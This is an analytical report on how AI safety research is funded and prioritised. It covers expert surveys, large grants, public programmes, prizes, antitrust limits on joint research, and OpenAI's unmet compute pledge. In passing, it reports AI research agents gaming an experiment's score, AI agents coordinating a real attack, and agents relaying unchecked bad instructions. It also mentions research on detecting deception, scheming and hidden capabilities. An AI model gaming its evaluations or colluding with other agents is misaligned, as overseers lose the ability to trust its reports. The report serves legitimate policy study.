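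Alignment theory tries to explain, or ideally prove, why a training method will produce a safe model. Success could give people confidence before they train a dangerous system, but nobody knows whether it is likely. Companies do relatively little of this work. Resolution, the nonprofit that received Coefficient Giving's largest grant, believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical. Resolution has an obvious interest in that view, but OpenAI also argues that foundational work unlike its own will become especially important if today's dominant methods fail to scale as expected. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division among the backers of its Alignment Project, so several companies are willing to fund some outside research of this kind.

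A funder who wants measurable progress within two years should therefore lean towards monitoring. One who mainly wants to pay for work that companies will neglect has more reason to fund theory.

### What 53 researchers recommended

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one area. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable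 advances.

The survey team ranked the areas by multiplying each area's two average scores. The table lists some of the highest-ranked areas and three that respondents thought important but hard.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
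| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Security when many AI agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.3 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
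| Iterated distillation and amplification (building up oversight step by step with AI help) | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Theoretical work on why neural networks train as they do ranked near the bottom.

The exact order of the areas means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and they advise readers to treat the results as directional. The high scores for monitoring agents and finding hidden capabilities are more reliable because more people rated those areas.

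The survey's comparison of fields would be flawed even with a larger sample, because hardly anyone rated all of them. The ranking mostly compares security researchers' opinions of security with interpretability researchers' opinions of interpretability, so a field can rank above a more promising one because its researchers are more optimistic. The invitations probably made this worse, because they went mainly to people who had written prominent papers in each area, who presumably think their own subject is worthwhile. Responses were anonymous, so the survey team couldn't check for this bias. The bias also weakens one of the headline results, that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable.

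About half of the respondents who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. A survey of security officials might have produced a different list.

Under the survey's wording, a project that prevents a $10 billion cyberattack counts as important even if it does nothing to reduce the risk of human extinction. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes a much narrower approach, which funds only work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence. Its author puts the existential risk from other AI problems in the low tens of percent, but thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic. A funder with those beliefs could accept every rating in the survey and still choose different projects.

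### Other attempts to set priorities

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of an international conference in April 2025, groups technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Its contributors came from universities, companies and governments, and included American and Chinese researchers. Their agreement is useful to governments looking for subjects to cooperate on. But a document that needs so many people's agreement tends to be broad, and O'Brien and colleagues note that it doesn't rank its subjects. A funder can find support in it for almost any technical project.

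Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* gives a more specific ranking, listing the ten most important areas of AI security separately from the ten most cost-effective. The cost-effective ones are shared tools, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tend to need government partnerships or deep technical research, for example to make confidential computing (which protects data and code while a chip is processing them) widely usable. Respondents to the 2025 survey similarly rated confidential computing 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, and they rated several other security areas even lower for tractability. This agreement is a good reason not to reject security work just because $10 million wouldn't achieve much.

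Other 2026 surveys rank dangers or policies, which only partly helps funders choose research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce harm, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for several, including weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and inequality and unemployment. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would make at least one catastrophe about 71% likely. The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but this calculation is a reason to be careful with the individual estimates. A large risk may still be a poor target for research if new laws or welfare payments would reduce it more cheaply.

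Surveys also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that closed on 15 July, just before the attack on Hugging Face became known. O'Brien and colleagues finished theirs more than a year earlier, when few people had seen AI agents do much damage, but their respondents still put every area of multi-agent research in the top 30. That ranking looks prescient now that OpenAI's agents have coordinated a real attack.

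### When experts disagree about the past

Experts disagree even about the value of research that has already happened. In a discussion started by *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been pretty bad for the safety field overall because talented people could have done something else. Respondents to the 2025 survey ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th. Neither judgement is disinterested, because Shlegeris runs an organisation that competes with interpretability projects for researchers and grants, and the survey's raters had chosen interpretability as a field they knew.

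Braun complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Shlegeris replied that an air of ambition had probably made interpretability research worse, though he was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, had pursued its ambitious programme.

Experts can reliably tell a funder which problems are unsolved, which methods have failed and who is competent. Their estimates of how much a research direction will reduce the chance of catastrophe are much less reliable, because they have never been able to check such estimates against outcomes. Averaging more opinions doesn't solve this if the experts all read the same papers and share the same assumptions.

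### The $160 million bet on theory

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, brings together researchers from the British institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs. The full $160 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which Irving's team ran.

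The money will support two kinds of theoretical work. The first seeks a better scientific understanding of how training shapes a network's behaviour. The second seeks asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time, data and other inputs. For example, in a method called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and a theorem might show that honest arguments win once both systems play as well as possible. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so it wants to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then move actual training closer to those assumptions.

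A theorem of this kind would be useless if training never reached the outcome it describes. Research on how networks learn might show whether training can reach it, which is one reason to put both groups in the same organisation. Resolution also expects proofs to help with automation. Agents can game an experiment's score, as Anthropic's did, and a theory gives researchers a second way to catch false progress. But the proofs will describe simplified versions of the problem, so the researchers will still need experiments.

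Resolution admits that it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it is pursuing several at once. If it pursued five independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 41%. But suppose all five needed automated research to arrive in time. If that had a 50% chance of happening, and each approach then had an independent 20% chance, each would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall to 34%. Automation looks like a shared weakness, because Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. This arithmetic leaves out one point in Resolution's favour, which is that partial successes in different areas may combine into something useful.

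The grant does well on neglectedness, since Resolution knew of no other large organisation focused on alignment theory. How much research the grant adds is less clear. Many of the first staff already worked on alignment, and Resolution acknowledges that its recruitment may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere. It plans to grow to between 40 and 80 people in two years but mostly won't take beginners who need a lot of mentoring. The field's headcount may therefore grow by much less than Resolution's, and some of the grant's benefit will come from giving existing researchers more compute, engineers and contact with one another.

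Making part of the grant conditional was sensible because Coefficient Giving can keep up to $52 million if hiring goes badly. Resolution would also publicise evidence that alignment is very hard, which it thinks is easier from outside a company. A negative result could be worth the money if it persuaded developers to slow down.

### How far funders depart from the survey

Resolution's programme includes iterated amplification and getting models to reveal what they know. The 2025 respondents rated both as important but hard to advance with $10 million. Resolution has $160 million, so the grant doesn't contradict their ratings, but the survey provides no evidence on whether that amount would be enough.

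Coefficient Giving's other large grants are closer to what the survey's respondents favoured. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) highlights more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI to measure and forecast AI progress. Together these nearly match the Resolution grant. The clearest gap is in security. None of the AI safety grants highlighted there is for protecting model weights or supply chains, though the survey report recommended coordinated programmes for AI-specific security, costing more than $10 million each.

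Macroscopic Ventures supports multi-agent research and makes cooperation between AI systems one of its priorities. The case for this work is that agents that pass every test individually may still fail together, for instance by relaying a bad instruction that each treats as already checked by another. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding shared test environments for studying such failures, and they think this is feasible for less than $10 million.

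Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces up to $50,000 per researcher in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Coefficient Giving could have made 3,200 grants of $50,000 for the price of Resolution. The company, which had recently released open-weight models, suggests research on safeguards that survive further training. It also suggests applying differential technological development to a single model, through training that improves the model's ability to defend computers much more than its ability to attack them.

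Small grants suit this work because a team can cheaply try to break a safeguard on an existing model, and many teams will think of more attacks than one will. The credits don't pay salaries, though, and would be of little use to a mathematician trying to prove a theorem about debate. They also bring users to the company's product.

What gets funded also depends on who works at the foundations. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Even if each knew a different one of the survey's 105 areas, at least 45 areas would have no grantmaker who knew them. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* describes a specialist in interpretability and theory who funded dozens of projects, many by capable researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The author suspects that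 other neglected areas of similar value lack such a person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals partly so its staff could look for people to fill gaps that applicants had missed. This approach may well find better projects, but it gives a few people even more influence over the field.

### Spending now or waiting

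Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to hire and plan. It argues that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years. Research also compounds, since an early result can change what everyone else works on. Resolution similarly argues that separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will get very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

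The main reason to wait is that AI is making research cheaper. Suppose a foundation invests $100 million for a year, earns 10%, and finds that better models have halved the cost of a given piece of research. It can now buy 2.2 times as much. Waiting is then worthwhile unless there is more than about a 55% chance that the research would come too late. Funders will also know more in a year about which methods work. Resolution's history supports some patience. It says frontier models have only recently become able to make nontrivial progress on theory, so an equally large grant for automated theory in 2024 would probably have bought much less.

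But the example assumes that a foundation can turn money into research as soon as it decides to spend. An organisation that needs two years to recruit a good team can't start work as soon as the cheap models arrive if it is funded only then. Funders can deal with this by paying for people and institutions early and holding back some of the money for compute, roughly as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. They should also pay early for research that is needed before a particular danger arises, such as tests for whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

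Coefficient Giving went from its first conversation with Resolution to a confirmed grant in six weeks. It took 12 days to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If AI could become dangerous within three years, saving several months is valuable, but a quick decision by two people makes it easier to miss a serious mistake. It would make sense to keep the fast process for small grants and ask a few hostile reviewers to look at the largest.

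### If AI shares crash

A funder who waits also risks losing the money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, asks how likely frontier developers are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen collected comments from about five people, one of whom thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude had estimated 10%. That estimate is weak evidence, but even a 10% chance matters when so many donors hold the same kind of asset.

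Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily invested in AI, as are the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the developers. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that valued Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic in the billions. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion at the offer price. An 80% fall in the share price would reduce that to about $22 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they couldn't avoid a crash this winter even if they saw it coming.

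A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that funding might be worth much less if AI had crashed. If shares fall because AI stops improving, safety research becomes less urgent. But shares could also fall because of high interest rates or a price war, or because the government shuts down one developer in favour of another, a possibility Chen raises. In those cases, capabilities could keep advancing while safety groups laid people off.

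*AI stocks could crash* points out that some donors hold AI shares deliberately. This strategy, called mission hedging, gives them more money in futures where AI advances fastest and safety research is most urgent. It works only as long as share prices rise with the danger. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* argues that donors hold far too much Anthropic stock. If Anthropic does very well, safety funders will be rich and an extra dollar will matter less, so they should prefer investments that do well in other circumstances. It suggests alternatives such as AI funds bought with borrowed money, which would protect donors if Anthropic fell behind its rivals but could increase their losses if the whole industry crashed.

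Large sales would have drawbacks. The same piece roughly estimates that selling 10% of Anthropic's shares over six months would lower the price by about 8%, and notes that investors might lose confidence if the founders sold most of their holdings. A donor could instead sell only enough to cover the next two or three years of promised grants, so that grantees could keep their researchers through a crash.

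## Grants, prizes, public laboratories and joint research

Philanthropic funding for AI safety research could shrink quickly if AI shares crash, so funding from governments and companies also matters. They can give grants, run public laboratories, offer prizes, promise to buy a product or do research together. These instruments differ mainly in when researchers get the money and who bears the loss if the research fails.

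| Instrument | When the money arrives | Who loses if the research fails | Safety research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Before the work | The funder | New ideas from many fields |
| Directed programme | In stages, towards one goal | The funder | Tools whose parts have to fit together |
| Public laboratory | Every year | Taxpayers | Repeated or secret tests of new models |
| Prize | After a success | The contestants | Problems with a reliable test |
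| Purchase commitment | On delivery | The supplier | Products such as secure hardware |
| Joint research | During the work | The participating companies | Tests and methods every developer needs |

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

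The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. The maximum award was £1 million and the average was about £450,000. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. Those projects were presumably weaker, but the institute had chosen them over about 700 others, so researchers could probably have made good use of a somewhat larger fund.

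According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. This support matters most to people from outside the field. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and economics departments don't usually have much computing power.

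Safety research funded by independent grants can also advance AI capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a way to make the results of training more predictable, which could help researchers steer models towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

Canada's part of the project is small. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million and chose four projects. Each receives $165,000 for one year and may get funding for a second. The first year costs $660,000, so the remaining $340,000 could extend only two of the projects, even if none of it went on compute. One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary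 tests to catch. Researchers can try out a statistical method in a year, but training a doctoral student takes much longer.

The institute originally planned to open another round in summer 2026. It now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change, but one may be that Geoffrey Irving, whose team ran the project, now leads the theory nonprofit Resolution. A single round gives universities little incentive to create permanent posts in alignment, and it leaves the new researchers it attracted looking for another funder.

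### A programme with one goal

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also backs the Alignment Project, designed its own safety programme, Safeguarded AI, very differently. ARIA chose one goal, to have AI agents model critical systems and verify them mathematically, and it pays different teams to build parts of the solution. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total.

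Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid. Someone first has to describe the grid mathematically and set limits that it must never exceed. The AI system then has to prove that its controller respects those limits, in a form that a simple program can check. One group of ARIA's teams is developing a shared language for these descriptions and proofs, another is building the software platform, and others are working on applications.

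An open call for proposals probably wouldn't produce parts that fit together this well. But a directed programme also concentrates risk. If the shared language proves impractical, much of the work that depends on it will lose its value, whereas one failed Alignment Project grant has little effect on the other 59. The proofs would also be only as reliable as the description of the grid. ARIA can limit its losses by changing the programme as it learns. It lists some of its theory projects as closed and others as active, and it is currently taking applications for work on cybersecurity.

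### Public laboratories

Governments can also employ safety researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to leading models, and few universities could get that access at any price.

A public laboratory suits work that must continue for years, such as testing each new model for dangerous capabilities. Repeating a test on a new model rarely makes an exciting paper, so academics have little reason to do it. A government laboratory can also handle findings that are too dangerous to publish. Its staff keep their salaries when an idea fails, which makes it easier for them to report negative results.

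Taxpayers pay for those failures and have few ways to judge secret work. A public laboratory can also lose staff to better-funded employers, as the British institute lost researchers to Resolution. The laboratory depends on developers' goodwill for access unless a law requires them to provide it.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has spent much less on safety grants than on using AI for science. The National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme covered 2023 and 2024 and seems to have had no direct successor. The foundation is now contributing to the Genesis Mission, a national programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

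In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* set out commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The total is nearly 140 times the size of the Alignment Project. The mission's 18 challenges range from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. None of them concerns alignment, interpretability or human oversight of AI, and the announcement doesn't reserve any share of the money for safety. The closest is a challenge to detect biological threats early, which would help if somebody used AI to make a pathogen but wouldn't make the AI itself safer.

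Some individual projects may still produce useful safety research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first 278 projects came from more than 5,000 applications. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the largest award is $60 million over three years to help design nuclear reactors. That award is bigger than the whole Alignment Project, which is worth about $36 million.

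The comparison shows that the US government can organise a lot of AI research quickly, although the two totals aren't annual budgets and the Genesis Mission was never meant to be a safety programme. Reserving 1% of the $5 billion for safety would provide $50 million. Access to the Energy Department's supercomputers might be worth even more to safety researchers who have many ideas they lack the chips to test.

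### What grants have caused in other fields

Nobody has measured how much extra safety research these programmes caused. Comparing grant winners with unsuccessful applicants would be misleading, because the winners probably had better proposals and might have done well without the money. Economists have found ways to deal with this problem in other fields.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. The department ranked applicants, which let Howell compare companies just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. These companies were presumably similar in quality, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant. Howell found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital and greatly increased its patenting and revenue. In an earlier version of the paper,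 *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the chance of attracting venture capital rose from 10% to 19%.

These grants were only $150,000 each. The department asked for no matching money and took no shares, so it carried the risk of failure. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of cash. Later grants of $1 million had almost no measurable effect, apart from a small increase in patents weighted by citations. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell adds that almost 40% of the early winners never applied for the larger grant, and finds evidence that the weaker companies were more likely to apply.

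This is good evidence for small grants to people who can't otherwise afford to test an idea, such as a university group that needs compute. It is much weaker evidence against large safety grants, because a successful energy company can raise its next million dollars from private investors, while an alignment theory group usually can't. Patents and revenue also don't measure whether a project made AI safer.

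The British institute could run a similar study by following its 60 funded projects and the 41 it shortlisted but rejected. With so few projects, the study would detect only a large effect, so adding several more funding rounds would make it far more useful.

Medical research provides evidence about larger programmes. The rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons largely unrelated to how promising the areas are. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) gave a figure of 3.1, from a different version of the study. In a review of the work, *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*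 (2018), the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette highlights that the public money did not measurably crowd out private research.

Companies would probably use publicly funded AI research too, which is encouraging if the research produces a better way to monitor agents. But private use is a less reliable sign of success in AI than in medicine. A drug company that builds on public research is usually trying to treat a disease, whereas an AI developer might use an interpretability finding to build a more capable model. AI safety is also a smaller and newer field than the one the NIH funds, so it may not be able to absorb extra money as easily.

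*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines whether public research funding increases private research spending. It uses changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. Across industries in rich countries, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 4% to 6%, depending on the version of the paper.

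If AI works the same way, public safety funding won't simply replace what companies would have spent. But the study counts all of a company's research. A developer that wins a government safety contract might hire more people and buy more chips, then use most of them to improve its next model. A funder would need to track the developer's safety and capability spending separately to know what the extra private money bought.

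### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for success. Suppose a safety project costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of working. A funder could give the team a $500,000 grant or offer a $5 million prize. If only one team enters, both options cost the funder $500,000 on average. But with the prize, the team loses $500,000 nine times out of ten. Most university groups couldn't afford to enter, and a company would probably want a bigger prize to justify the risk.

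Prizes are most useful when a funder doesn't know who is likely to solve a problem, since anyone can enter. They can also attract many more attempts than the funder pays for, though some will duplicate one another.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The supplier still takes the risk that the product won't work, but has a committed buyer if it does. A government could similarly promise to buy 10,000 tamper-proof devices that record how much AI training a chip does. Such a contract would be harder to write for a theory of how models generalise from their training.

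Both instruments need a result the funder can check, because contestants will aim for whatever the rules reward. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, some agents gamed the scoring, and the best method worked only about half as well on coding as on chat data. A prize based on the chat score would have paid in full for a method that didn't transfer well to coding.

A funder could reduce this problem by keeping the final test secret, limiting the number of entries and holding back part of the prize until the method works on a larger model. A public laboratory would be a sensible judge, since it has access to models and no product to sell.

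Prizes work better for finding flaws than for proving that a model is safe. Judges can confirm that an attack bypasses a safeguard by repeating it, but if no contestant succeeds, the safeguard may be strong or the contestants may not have tried hard enough. Some alignment theory also suits prizes because a computer can check a formal proof. But the funder would have to choose in advance which theorem is worth proving, and that choice is a large part of the research.

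### Joint research and antitrust law

Rival developers can share the cost of research they all need. In the earlier example, a technique that costs $10 million would save each of five developers $4 million. If each contributed $2 million, each would gain $2 million if the technique worked and lose at most $2 million if it failed. This arrangement suits common safety tests, information about attacks and methods of securing models, but not research that would reveal a developer's best training methods to its competitors.

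AI companies already cooperate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), SpaceX's AI division and smaller companies don't belong to it. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

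American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would probably apply this more lenient standard to a joint project to detect deceptive models. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because a court might see it as an illegal restriction on output, and courts aren't very receptive to public safety as a justification.

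Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even legal cooperation. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. He said that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In late 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

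The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for research ventures that notify the government. According to Just Security, it will rarely help, because researchers need to exchange urgent findings without first drawing up a formal contract. This objection is reasonable for an ongoing attack, but less so for a planned three-year research programme with a budget and staff. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

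### The proposed safety exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce certain AI risks, including weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, provided they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

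Assistance includes staff, software, hardware and data, so the exemption could probably cover a joint safety laboratory. But a company relying on it would have to prove that it acted exclusively to reduce the listed risks, with at most an insubstantial part of its action serving another purpose. Research that also makes models much more capable might fail that test. For example, training from human feedback made models both safer and more useful, and a company that had developed it with a rival might struggle to prove that profit played almost no part.

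The bill's safeguards are uneven. The Justice Department could ask a court to block an agreement if it showed that the agreement would probably increase the risks overall. However, the bill explicitly bans price-fixing and dividing up markets for exchanges of information and assistance, but not for agreements to delay. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, so the public might never learn that rival developers had agreed to hold back a model.

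Just Security's article argues that abuse would be highly unlikely, though its writers had advised the bill's sponsors. Opponents are more suspicious. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

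Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies could help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct than a law, but it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. When the government faced a similar problem with cybersecurity, the agencies issued guidance on sharing information about attacks in April 2014, and Congress added a legal exemption 20 months later. Issuing guidance first would make sense for AI too, particularly for research that doesn't restrict anybody's products.

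The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5105 (119th)*, lists the Senate bill as still in the Judiciary Committee. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. If the separate bill doesn't pass before the new Congress starts in January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies, so they may be slow to relax antitrust law for the largest ones.

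States might act sooner. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can authorise developers to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The state would normally have to supervise the arrangement, which requires technical staff that most states don't have.

A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by paying an independent laboratory to do the research and publish the results for every developer at once. The developers could contribute money and models without agreeing on what to release or when. The Alignment Project already works roughly this way, since rival companies pay into the fund and a public body chooses the research.

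## Required safety spending and levies

Grants, prizes and joint research all depend on voluntary funding. A government could instead require frontier developers to spend more on safety, or charge them a levy to fund outside researchers. Neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety. OpenAI once voluntarily promised a minimum share, and the outcome shows that a law would have to define such a requirement in detail.

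### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning AI much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems in that time.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from a budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published a paper on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the problem Anthropic later gave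 its automated researchers. But one source said the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources' account fits what Leike wrote publicly when he left, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

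It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment's allocation may not have been the whole amount.

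In a 2024 letter posted on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That category is broader than the alignment of superintelligence, so OpenAI could count more of its existing work towards the 20%.

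Because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date", it also shrank relative to the company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year after July 2023, 20% of the 2023 stock would be 2.5% of its compute in July 2026. A law would therefore have to define the stock, the period and the work that counts. It would also have to let someone outside the company check compliance, since Superalignment's researchers knew about the shortfall months before the public did.

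### Whether a fixed share makes sense

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and others, asked for more. According to Gan's summary, it proposed that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. A company with a $10 billion research budget would then spend at least $3.3 billion a year, about six times what the five large philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. "Ethical use" presumably includes subjects such as bias and privacy, so some of the money would pay for work that most of the field doesn't consider safety research.

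A fixed share is attractive mainly because it binds every developer equally. A company that is alone in spending more on safety may fall behind its rivals, but it loses much less ground if they all have to do the same. The safety budget also rises automatically as capability research grows, and legislators don't have to decide which safety research is best.

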